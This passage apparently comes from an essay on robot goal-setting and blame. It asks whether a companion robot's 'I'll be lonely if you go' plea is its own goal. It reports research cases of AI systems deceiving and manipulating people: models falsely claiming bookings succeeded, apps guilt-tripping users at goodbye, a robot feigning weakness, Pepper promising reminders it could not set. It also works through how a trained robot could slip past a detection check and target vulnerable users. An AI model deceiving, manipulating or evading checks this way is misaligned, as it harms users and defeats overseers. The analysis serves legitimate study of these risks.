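The robot in version A does none of this; it only plays a line that a designer wrote. Pianca and Santucci would call it automatic, like a driverless underground train, because it follows a fixed program and cannot learn.

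### Learning how to do an assigned task

The robot in version B learned its plea through reinforcement learning. What it does in each situation depends on its policy, written π. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount γ is a number above 0 and at most 1, and a lower γ makes later rewards count for less. The developer writes the reward function, the rule that sets the reward for each outcome. The machine normally receives only the rewards and has no access to the rule (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*).

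Suppose the developer awards one point for every minute the owner stays in the room and sets γ at 1. When the owner says goodnight, the robot estimates that she will stay two more minutes whether it says "Sleep well" or "I'll be lonely if you go". It tries the plea, and she sits down again, which earns it a point for the next minute. It already estimates that, once she is seated, asking about her childhood will keep her there another nine minutes.

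The robot can now correct its estimate for the plea. In Q-learning, a method that Butlin (2022) describes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the size of the error is:

reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − (old estimate) = 1 + 9 − 2 = 8

If the robot corrects half of the error each time, its estimate for the plea rises from 2 to 6, whether or not the robot is lonely. The next evening, it will rank the plea above "Sleep well". Most of the plea's credit comes from the question about her childhood, which the robot could ask only because the plea had made her sit down.

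Version B therefore reaches the first degree of goal setting. The robot found the remark, but people supplied the task, the scoring and the range of things it could say.

### Choosing tasks and discovering new ones

At the second degree, a robot chooses which task on a list to work on. A companion robot that can practise telling stories, reminding its owner to take her pills or leading her through stretching exercises might concentrate on whichever it is improving at fastest. People still write the list, define success at each task and set the standard by which the robot chooses.

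At the third degree, people do not supply the list. Researchers give the robot intrinsic motivation, an idea they took from psychology, where it explains why animals and people explore even when nobody rewards them for it. One form of it rewards learning progress, which is the recent fall in the robot's own prediction error:

r = (earlier prediction error) − (latest prediction error)

Suppose a robot tries to predict when things will happen in its owner's flat, and earns a point for each minute by which its error falls. It is always right about the clock, so it earns nothing for that. It is usually about six minutes out about the next car to pass, and it never improves because the traffic is random, so it earns nothing for that either. But its error about how long the owner will stay after saying goodnight falls from eight minutes to five, which earns it three points. The robot therefore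 starts paying more attention to goodnights.

It can then make up goals about them. Colas and colleagues define a goal for a learning machine as a description paired with a function that measures progress towards it. The robot might generate the goal g, "the owner is seated five minutes after saying goodnight", and give itself a reward R of 1 when this happens and 0 when it does not. It then trains a policy that takes the goal into account:

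π(action | situation, g), adjusted to increase E[ total R for g ]

The robot stores what happened, updates its policy and picks another goal. It could learn to plead this way even though nobody had asked it to prolong conversations. Colas and colleagues call machines that choose their own goals autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end".

People still supply the robot's curiosity, and often much more. The simplest autotelic machines choose only from a range of goals that engineers have described in advance, along with how to measure success. More advanced ones learn to represent new goals and to judge whether they have achieved them.

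Whether a machine counts as choosing its own goals can depend on where people draw its boundary. Agent57, a program that plays Atari video games, includes a mechanism that decides before each round how much weight to give to curiosity and how much to the game's score. Its creators treated this mechanism as something outside the agent that adjusts its reward. Colas and colleagues point out that if we count the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic, meaning that it chooses its own goals, although its behaviour is the same. A robot company could similarly describe one product either as a robot that chooses its own goals or as a robot whose goals come from the company's software. This choice should not affect how much blame the company deserves.

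Pianca and Santucci regard curious robots as a first concrete example of artificial autonomy, because the final goal "be curious" is so general that it leaves the robot free to develop in unexpected directions. Most of this research, they add, takes place without people around, but a curious robot in a care home would be experimenting on the residents.

The generality of the goal does matter for Danaher's Cyrano question of whose motives a signal serves. In version B, the plea serves the company's wish for longer conversations. If a curious robot learned the same plea, the company might have had no such wish. Critics would then have to accuse the company of carelessly letting the robot experiment on people, rather than of wanting the result.

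### Goals given in words

A robot that runs on a language model can receive a goal in ordinary language. The company might instruct it to keep the owner cheerful, and the owner might ask it to remind her about a hospital appointment. These goals come from people, but the robot may form other goals to achieve them.

Rolf and Crook, in *What if*, discuss two ways a future robot could acquire goals its designers had not thought of. The first is by instruction. If someone asks a household robot to fetch cash from a bank, it needs new goals such as crossing the road and queuing at the machine. A robot built for use indoors, where it can pick up whatever its owner wants, may not understand ownership and might see nothing wrong with stealing the money. The second is by taking the initiative. A robot pet that notices its owner is lonely might invite a friend of hers to visit, or it might telephone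 an escort service.

Rolf and Crook observe that planning programs have long broken goals into subgoals, but that these subgoals stay within the original design because a person set the top-level goal. Such subgoals can still be harmful. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, mention a care robot that might put its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. Likewise, a robot instructed to keep its owner company could form the subgoal of making her believe that it is lonely. Nobody would have given it the goal of deceiving her, yet it would still have only executive autonomy.

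A language model can also produce the same sentence without any such plan. In the first stage of its training, a model learns to predict the next word in a text. People and fictional robots often say that they will be lonely, so the model may produce the line simply because it fits the conversation. Butlin argues that models with only this training do not have goals. The model's prediction of one word does not change which text it is given next, so it cannot learn to say something for its effect on what comes later.

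Butlin was writing about models such as GPT-3, and he mentions that developers sometimes train language models further by reinforcement learning. If that training rewards whole conversations, his reason for denying that the models have goals no longer applies. An investigator would therefore need to know a robot's instructions and both stages of its training to find out why it pleads.

### Aims that differ from the objective

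Training can also leave a robot with an aim that is neither the developer's objective nor a step towards it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained program often ran past it and skilfully reached the end of the level. The objective was to get the coin, but the program had learned to head for the end of the level.

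Something similar could happen in version B. The developer rewards the robot for the minutes its owner spends in the room, but during training, owners who stay nearly always keep answering it. The robot might learn to seek either her presence or her replies. If she fell asleep in her chair, a robot that sought her presence would keep quiet, while one that sought her replies would wake her up.

An aim of this kind complicates the claim that robots only carry out goals that people gave them. The developer did not choose replies as a goal, and may not even know that the robot seeks them. The robot did not choose this goal either, but came to seek replies because they happened to coincide with the reward, much as a child may pick up an accent without deciding to. A robot can therefore have a goal that nobody gave it and that it did not set itself.

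A company might say that it had asked only for long conversations and that the robot had developed aims of its own. If "its own" means only that the aims differ from the objective the company set, that difference is no reason to blame the robot. It may excuse the company, depending on whether careful testing would have revealed it.

### What counts as having a goal

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when a trained robot literally "seeks" something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is an undemanding test. Roughly, something has a goal if people can usefully understand its behaviour by supposing that it is trying to achieve that goal. Supposing a goal adds nothing in version A, because anyone who knows the rule can already predict when the recording will play. In version B, supposing that the robot is trying to keep its owner in the room may let someone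 correctly predict that it will ask her a question if the plea fails.

Rolf and Crook warn that a goal an observer uses to explain a machine's behaviour may not exist inside the machine. They distinguish it from an intentional goal, which the machine represents and uses to guide its behaviour. Version B might have only the kind of goal an observer attributes to it, if training produced just a set of habits that together look like a plan.

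In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test based on cause and effect. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently and it could find this out. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

Their main example is a mouse on a patch of ice, with cheese on one side. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

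0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse goes left, its chance of finding the cheese is only 0.3. If experimenters then put the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time, a mouse that learns about the change will start going left. This shows that it was going right to get the cheese.

A tester could do the same with the goodnight line by recruiting owners who leave sooner when a robot pleads. Version A's robot would keep playing its recording. Version B's robot would drop the plea and pass if it still learned from its conversations, but if the developer had frozen its policy before sale, it would probably keep pleading and fail.

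Kenton and colleagues accept that most trained policies are not agents after training. They say that the training process is the agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. Similarly, a thermostat cannot adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. By the same reasoning, the robot in version A together with its designer is also an agent. For both robots, this shifts attention back to the people who made them.

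A robot that runs on a language model is harder to classify. Even if its developer no longer trains the model, the robot may stop pleading for the rest of the evening after its owner tells it that pleading makes her want to leave. It would then have adapted to a change in the effects of its actions, as the test requires.

Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about robots that have stopped learning. In his view, a system acts if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that took their later effects into account, and it remains an agent after the learning stops. The plea in version B meets this condition because the robot learned it partly through its effects on the conversations that followed. An image classifier doesn't meet it, because its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph it receives next.

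Butlin's account also has an odd consequence for companion robots. Suppose a rival company copies the robot in version B by training a model to imitate transcripts of the original's conversations. The copy might plead at the same moments, but Butlin would say that it is not an agent, because its training did not depend on the effects of its remarks. This may be reasonable if the question is why the plea exists. But someone who wants to know what the copy will do next, or whether it is safe to leave with a lonely person, has little reason to treat it differently from the original.

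Neither account makes the goal the robot's own in any strong sense. Butlin describes minimal agency, which a program can have by learning to play video games for points that someone else chose to award. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which it acts. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence but is not his reason for staying away. Similarly, the points the robot earned explain why it pleads but do not show that it pleads in order to earn points or to keep anyone company.

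Pim Haselager, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, proposed in 2005 that a goal belongs to a robot if it arises from the robot's continuing effort to keep its body stable. Achieving the goal has to matter to the robot's own success or failure, but the robot does not have to choose it freely. Finding a charger before the battery runs out might qualify. In version B, nothing happens to the robot's body if the owner goes to bed, so the goal of keeping her from going to bed would not be its own.

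Haselager's proposal explains why hunger seems to belong to an animal in a way that a high score does not belong to a computer. But it is a poor guide to responsibility. A company could build a robot whose battery charged only while someone was talking to it. Keeping people in conversation might then be the robot's own goal in Haselager's sense, but the company would have designed it that way to get longer conversations. The company would be at least as much to blame for the robot's pleading as the one in version B.

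### Whether a robot could change its final goal

The fourth degree requires the robot to set its own final goals. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada gives a reason to think that a robot built on reinforcement learning could never do this. He imagines an agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes. The agent might choose grapes by accident, or because it does not know which actions lead to cheese, but it cannot choose them knowingly and competently. It also cannot learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function determines what counts as successful learning.

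Giving the agent a second reward function for choosing the first does not help, because the second would itself be fixed. A designer could instead tell the agent to do whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. Sripada replies that the designer could equally have told it to do whatever serves its selfish interests, and the agent could not have rejected either instruction. He concludes that no agent of this kind can truly be morally responsible.

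His argument resembles Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about values that someone else installed, but he thinks it plausible that people are reinforcement learners too. If they are, his argument implies that they are not responsible for their actions either, so it would not show that people are responsible for what robots do.

Sripada's claim is most convincing for an agent that is still learning and estimates its rewards accurately. The program that ran past the coin was skilful, but it was not pursuing the reward. Sripada could call this a mistake that further training would correct, but a robot company may never do that training. The robot's behaviour then depends on what it learned rather than on the reward function. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) also counts among the field's dogmas the view that all goals can be understood as maximising a reward.

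Another argument for fixed goals is that a rational agent would not want to change its final goal. Totschnig attributes this argument to several writers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro. Suppose the robot in version C, which seeks company for its own sake, considers seeking solitude instead. It can predict that it would then have less company. This is a bad result by its only final goal, so it will keep that goal.

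Totschnig thinks this rests on questionable assumptions about goals. In Pianca and Santucci's summary, he objects that people do sometimes change their ultimate ends, and that the ability to reconsider them is a sign of intelligence. He also holds that an agent's understanding of its goals depends on its understanding of the world, so a machine that developed a general understanding of the world and itself might change its final goal in the process.

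The robot in version C, for example, might at first count any hour someone sits beside it as company. After learning more about people, it might notice that an owner who stays out of guilt is hardly keeping it company, and stop pleading. A defender of fixed goals could say that the robot has kept its goal and merely understood it better. That is plausible here, but less so with each further change. If the robot later decided that its owner's sleep mattered more than its own company, it would be strange to say that it still had its original goal.

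Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to the fixed-goal argument on different grounds. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal and so cannot be failing to take the means to it. Abandoning the goal is therefore at no point irrational in this sense. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that rationality requires the agent to keep it.

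A critic can answer that the robot must decide whether to change its goal while it still has that goal, and that a machine built to choose whatever best serves its goal would keep it, whether or not rationality required it to. This seems right about such a machine, but it does not follow that every trained robot is one. The robot would still need some reason to change its goal, and the better understanding of the world that Totschnig appeals to could be one.

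The fixed-goal argument also applies only to changes that an agent decides on. A developer can retrain a robot without its agreement, and learning can turn a means into an end, as when Castelfranchi's reluctant pianist comes to love the piano without deciding to. If version C came about through such learning, the robot would have a final goal that no person had chosen for it and that it had not decided to adopt.

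Wheeler's *Autonomy* sets a higher standard. It starts from three features that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thought made a system more autonomous: experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, those mechanisms arise from within rather than from an outside design, and the system can reflect on and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must be able to form a plan for its own life and revise it in light of evidence. The robot in version B has the first of Boden's features and perhaps a little of the second. Version C reaches the fourth degree of goal setting if it adopted its goal itself, but it would not be fully autonomous by Wheeler's standard if it could never assess whether company was worth seeking.

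Hooker and Kim set a stricter standard, objecting to definitions that make a machine autonomous simply because its goals are "generated from within". Following Kant, they argue that an autonomous action needs coherent reasons, and that reasons are coherent only if they would still work when everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. If every robot claimed to be lonely whenever this was convenient, owners would stop believing it and the claim would no longer keep anyone in the room. A robot that claimed to be lonely because it was convenient would therefore not be acting autonomously. Hooker and Kim conclude that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical.

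Blame cannot require this kind of autonomy, because that would excuse every liar. A salesman who hides a car's past accident from a buyer is to blame, even though he also relies on most sellers telling the truth and so does not act autonomously by this standard either.

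## How robots come to deceive through training, and what their makers can foresee

Investigators can ask how a trained robot came to mislead someone, and what its makers could have foreseen, whether or not the robot has goals of its own. Researchers have built several robots and chatbots that deceive. For some, a person wrote nearly every step of the deception, while for others people supplied only a score and a method for raising it.

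### False trails written by hand

Wagner and Arkin, in *Acting Deceptively*, wrote a program that lets a robot deceive an opponent. In their example, a robot has to hide from soldiers in one of three corridors. The program first checks whether the opponent's choice matters enough to the robot and whether the two have conflicting interests. Of 1,000 randomly generated situations, 19.1 per cent met both conditions. The program then predicts how each false signal on a list, such as muddy tracks leading to the wrong corridor, would change the opponent's beliefs, and picks the most useful one.

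In simulation, a seeker that chose a corridor at random would miss the hider about 67 per cent of the time. The hider escaped 78 per cent of the time when it had no information about the seeker's sensors, and 95 per cent when it had information on whether the seeker could see, hear and detect heat.

Wagner and Arkin also tried the program on small wheeled robots. The hider made ten trips to each hiding place to learn which coloured markers it tended to knock over on the way. It then drove towards one place, knocked over the markers along that route, and turned off to hide somewhere else. The seeker looked in the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials, only slightly more often than expected by chance. The hider often missed a marker or hit the wrong one, but in the 13 trials in which the hider left the intended trail, the seeker went the wrong way every time.

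This robot learned which markers fell on which route, but Wagner and Arkin wrote everything else, including the test for when to deceive. It is close to version A of the goodnight line, with a few learned details. Wagner and Arkin foresaw the deception, since it was the purpose of the program, and they called for discussion of whether to regulate such robots.

### False signals that evolved

In 2007, the roboticist Dario Floreano and his colleagues reported that robots had evolved deceptive signals. The robots' control programs came from simulated evolution, in which a computer copies the more successful programs into the next generation with small random changes. As Wagner and Arkin describe the experiment, cooperative signals readily evolved when the robots in a colony were genetically similar. When the robots were dissimilar and the researchers selected successful individuals instead of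 successful colonies, some robots evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not.

Whether robots come to deceive probably depends on whether they compete as individuals or as colonies. A robot that sends its companions to the wrong place gains when individuals compete, because it keeps rivals away from the food, but it lowers its colony's shared score when whole colonies compete.

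Sharkey and Sharkey hold people responsible for evolved deception as well as hand-coded deception, even though nobody wrote the evolved robots' false signal. The results support them, since whether the robots became honest or deceptive depended on the researchers' choices. People therefore controlled the conditions for deception, but a designer might not have known what those conditions would produce. Someone might select robots individually just because that is easier to program. Since 2007, though, such a designer could have read about the danger.

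### Misleading someone as the best plan

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) describe a robot that deceives people although no one programmed or trained it to do so. The robot plans by calculating which actions will earn it the most reward, given a model of how a person will respond. The person does not know the robot's objective and tries to infer it from the robot's actions. She trusts the robot in the sense that she never suspects it of acting to influence her.

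In one example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, though not at the same time as the other. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end. In each round, carrying costs the robot 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries, and costs the person 0.25 times the square of hers. If the person knew the robot's costs, the robot would carry two plates in each round:

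robot: 4 − (0.2 × 2²) − (0.2 × 2²) = 2.4

person: 4

The robot scores more by bringing one plate in the first round and none in the second. The person concludes that plates are hard for it to carry, and brings two herself:

robot: 3 − (0.2 × 1²) = 2.8

person: 3 − (0.25 × 2²) = 2

The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table is one plate short. Depending on her starting beliefs, she may now estimate the robot's cost factor at 0.43 on average, more than twice the true figure. A person with the same starting beliefs who realised that the robot might be trying to influence her would not be deceived, and the robot would carry all the plates.

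Losey and Sadigh gave the robot an objective that differed from the person's and a model of the person as trusting. The robot's calculations then led it to mislead the person by looking weak, though Losey and Sadigh had never told it to.

Losey and Sadigh also asked ten volunteers to balance a pendulum on a screen with the help of a virtual robot. In some trials, the robot always helped. In others, it pushed the pendulum off balance at the start so that the volunteer would take over. This worked, but it also misled the volunteers about the robot's goal. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright was 5.60 for the helpful robot and only 3.45 for the disruptive one, although both had that goal. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well. Losey and Sadigh wrote the disruptive rule by hand, so the study is evidence that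 people misread such behaviour, but not that a robot would discover it on its own.

They suggest the technique could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient too little to do. A false belief might then benefit the person who holds it. But if a company rewards a robot for its owner's involvement and gives it a model that represents her as trusting, the company should expect the robot to exploit that trust.

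### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closer to version B. They took a small, safety-trained language model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of ratings, they retrained the model to favour the kinds of replies users had liked, then collected new ratings.

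In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and its booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking if she really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, users wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. It had seldom behaved badly before this training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

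Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from clues about their character, and gave everyone else proper advice.

They then tried to prevent the manipulation by mixing safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model trained on the filtered data stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

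All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. Another limit, which matters for version B, is that training over conversations of up to ten steps became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about slow manipulation over many evenings. It is more relevant to the goodnight line, whose effect is immediate.

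### The goodnight line in numbers

In Version B, suppose that when the owner says goodnight, a plain farewell extends the conversation by 0.2 minutes on average, a friendly question by 1.5, and "I'll be lonely if you go" by 4.0. A robot that tries all three and is rewarded for longer conversations will settle on the plea of loneliness.

The developer now adds a check that catches the plea half the time, and subtracts a penalty of P minutes from the reward whenever it does. The plea earns less than the question only if:

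4.0 − 0.5P < 1.5, so P > 5

If the check caught only one plea in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 25 minutes.

If the check catches half the pleas, a penalty of 6 minutes would cut their average gain to 1.0 minutes, which seems enough to deter them. But the robot could switch to a line that the check usually misses. Suppose it also tries "The house is so quiet without you", which adds 3.5 minutes and which the check catches only one time in ten. This line earns 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9 minutes on average, so the robot learns to say it instead. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about bookings.

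Even with a perfect check, the robot would still ask friendly questions, because the plain farewell earns the least reward. The developer can change this by leaving the minutes after someone says goodnight out of the reward. All three replies then earn nothing, so training no longer favours the plea.

Averages can also hide a few vulnerable owners. Suppose instead that the plea makes 98 out of 100 owners leave at once and keeps the other two talking for an hour. It then averages only 1.2 minutes, so a robot that treats everyone alike will prefer the question at 1.5. But a robot that can recognise the two owners will plead with them and question everyone else, earning:

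(98 × 1.5 + 2 × 60) ÷ 100 = 2.67

A developer who tested this robot with 50 randomly chosen people would have a 36 per cent chance of never hearing the plea. She would do better to deliberately include lonely and dependent people in her tests, or simulate them.

### Pleas and questions in companion apps

Companion chatbots have no bodies, but they provide the most direct evidence about pleas at bedtime. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging a few messages with a companion before saying goodbye. The apps responded to 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells with a manipulative tactic. Some replies appealed to guilt, and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such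 replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger at the pressure, not enjoyment, so a plea can manipulate someone who does not believe it. However, the tactics also made people more likely to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and needy or coercive language had the worst effects. A company that rewarded its robot for keeping customers for a year might therefore get fewer pleas than one that rewarded it for prolonging each conversation.

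These results do not show whether the lines came from a company's instructions or from training. Commercial products clearly use such lines, but they may not have learned them as in version B.

Training could plausibly produce deceptive behavior. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companies that earn money from engagement have an incentive to trigger people's urge to give care, for instance by simulating distress. It predicts that this will work best on users who are already attached. If so, a robot rewarded for the minutes people spend with it would get the most reward from pleading with its most devoted owners.

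*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports a related pattern in the records of heavy chatbot users. The rest of the conversation was over 50 per cent longer on average after a message in which a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience than after other messages. It was more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest. These messages may not have caused the longer conversations, since people who are attached to a chatbot may both invite such talk and stay longer. But if a company trained a robot on such records and rewarded each remark according to how long the conversation continued afterwards, it could reinforce claims of sentience even if those claims did not cause anyone to keep talking.

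Friendly questions can be a problem too. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with a question. When one man left for school, his companion said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) compared the constant questions to social media, and another had begun to avoid companion platforms after reading about manipulative goodbyes. A developer who replaces every plea with a question might make the pressure harder to notice without removing it.

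Training on users' approval has also caused problems in a general-purpose product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. It had not tested specifically for flattery before release, although some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

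### A care robot that promised reminders

A robot can also deceive people without being rewarded for it. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, tested a commercial care app on Pepper, a humanoid robot. The app sent what people said to OpenAI's ChatGPT and had Pepper speak the answers. The app could not set reminders, but Pepper promised to set them.

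When testers asked directly for a medication reminder, Pepper confirmed one in all 154 completed attempts. It also confirmed one in all 28 completed conversations that started with a general question such as "Who are you?", and in 26 of them it was the first to mention medication. In 28 of 36 free conversations, it confirmed a reminder and also agreed to remind the user to take ibuprofen together with torasemide, without warning that the two drugs can interact dangerously.

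The false promise is superficial state deception in Danaher's sense, because the robot claimed an ability it lacked. It is more dangerous than a robot's claim to be lonely, since a resident who relies on it may miss her pills. Yet nobody seems to have written the promise or gained anything from it. A language model playing a helpful carer can produce it because a helpful carer would answer that way.

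Ranisch and Haltaufderheide had expected the app to refuse, because its maker had adapted it for care and it usually declined medical questions. Their earlier trials with ChatGPT suggest that a maker could miss the problem by testing only in English. The models correctly said in English that they could not set reminders, but offered to do so in German.

### What makers control

Makers have more control over the objective than over any other part of training. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends letting conversations end naturally and not implying that the machine has needs the user must meet. A company can follow this advice by not rewarding its robot during training for each minute it keeps a user talking after they say goodnight. If the company keeps that reward, it has to rely on penalties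 and filters to counteract the behavior the reward encourages.

A company that rents its language model from another firm has less control over the training but still makes important design choices. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, attributes the risks of chatbots to their design as well as to the underlying models. The company writes the robot's instructions, decides whether the robot plays a character who gets lonely, and can have a simple program handle anything important. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide point out that older, rule-based software could easily provide real medication reminders.

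Makers can also test for pleas before selling a robot. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a language model check conversations for tactics that prolong them or make users dependent. Its checklist includes cliffhangers and guilt-inducing remarks such as "I thought you forgot about me". It also includes "It's so great to see you!", which many owners would want a companion robot to say, so makers would have to decide how much warmth to allow.

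Such tests are less reliable when the manipulation is subtle or aimed at only a few people. The models that Williams and colleagues had trained to manipulate users often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved their scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour. Language models used as judges detected blatant manipulation but could miss subtler forms. Williams and colleagues recommend checking a model on the kinds of conversations it had in training, which only whoever trained it can do. A care home or an outside inspector therefore cannot fully make up for a developer's failure to test.

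The model's own explanations are not a safe substitute either. When Williams and colleagues let their model reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, but those stated reasons may not have been what produced the replies.

After a robot goes on sale, its maker can look for patterns across many conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would best explain a behaviour, to transcripts of companion chatbots. One tentative finding is that Replika gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. Outsiders could use the method to check whether a robot pleads more with lonely people, because it requires transcripts but not access to the company's code. Recording what people say at bedtime is a serious intrusion, however, and a company that did it secretly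 would be deceiving its customers, even if its aim was to prevent deception.

The maker can also update the robot if monitoring reveals a problem. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its flattering model shows how much control this can give. But a robot company that relies on a supplier's service has less control, because an update may change the service's behaviour even after careful testing. A few days after Ranisch and Haltaufderheide first saw the false reminders in ChatGPT, they could no longer reproduce them in the paid version. The problem returned in some accounts when OpenAI introduced a memory feature.

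Makers do not control which sentences a learning robot will try, which owners will be susceptible to them, or exactly what those owners will believe. They keep more control if they turn off the robot's learning before they sell it.

### What makers could foresee, and from when

How good an excuse a developer has depends partly on what others had published when she was working, and published warnings have become more specific.

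Designers have had published evidence since 2007 that robots competing as individuals can evolve false signals. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz warned in 2011 that companies could exploit people's one-sided bonds with robots to sell them things. His warning was about deliberate exploitation, so it applies more directly to version A. Anyone building a robot that plans around people's trust has had access to Losey and Sadigh's work since 2019.

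Flattery was foreseeable in language models by 2022 or 2023. Williams and colleagues cite studies from those years which found that models tend to confirm users' beliefs and provided some evidence that training on human ratings contributes to this. In April 2023, *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, by Dula, Rosero and Phillips, gave makers of companion robots a warning about their own kind of product, that social robots could exploit emotional bonds with vulnerable users. The paper used the term "dark patterns", which is what designers call features that trick or pressure people.

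In November 2024, Williams and colleagues showed that a model could learn manipulation from users' ratings. They had chosen their settings because they expected such behavior. By August 2025, De Freitas and colleagues had documented guilt-inducing replies to users' goodbyes and measured their effect. A developer who in 2026 rewards a robot for each minute a user keeps talking after saying goodnight can hardly claim to be surprised when the robot pleads with the user to stay.

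Other results did surprise Williams and colleagues, who had not expected harmful behaviour to emerge so quickly, filters to work so badly or standard tests to miss so much. A developer who relied on a filter before their paper appeared had a reasonable excuse if it failed, but one who relies on a filter now should check whether the robot has found a way around it.

The false reminders are different because no one had rewarded the robot for promising reminders, so nobody could have predicted them from an objective. Still, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide found the problem by asking the robot a few simple questions in German, the language of all their tests. They could reasonably be surprised by the answers, but a company selling the app to German-speaking care homes should have asked the same questions first.

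## Whom people blame when a robot deceives

A company may deserve blame for never checking what its robot says at bedtime, but the owner who loses sleep may blame the robot. Researchers have studied such reactions by staging disputes between people and robots and by asking people to judge hypothetical cases.

### A robot that withheld a prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. After some small talk, Robovie offered them $20 if they could find seven items in a two-minute scavenger hunt. According to Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, the researchers made the hunt easy enough for everyone to win, but Robovie always insisted that the student had found only five items. When students objected, Robovie replied that it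 never made mistakes like that, and some students called it a liar.

In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students held Robovie at least partly accountable for the loss of the prize. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more than they would a vending machine. Only about 30 per cent thought it had emotions, so at least about a third of the students must have held it accountable without thinking it had any. Sparrow and Véliz, who think only something that can feel can be responsible, would have to say these students were mistaken.

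The figure of 65 per cent comes from only 40 participants, so the true share among similar students could easily be anywhere from half to 80 per cent. Robovie's own words may also have led participants to blame it, since Time reported that it told a student it was responsible for the decision. A company could have its own robot say something similar.

The students didn't know that a hidden person was operating Robovie or that the researchers had planned its false verdict. The deception was therefore hand-programmed, like version A of the goodnight line, but most of the students still held the robot accountable.

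### A receptionist that lied

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) asked 333 Americans about a hotel receptionist called Ken. A guest wants to see the manager, who doesn't like to be disturbed on Monday afternoons. Ken thinks she is in her office, but says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others read that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions.

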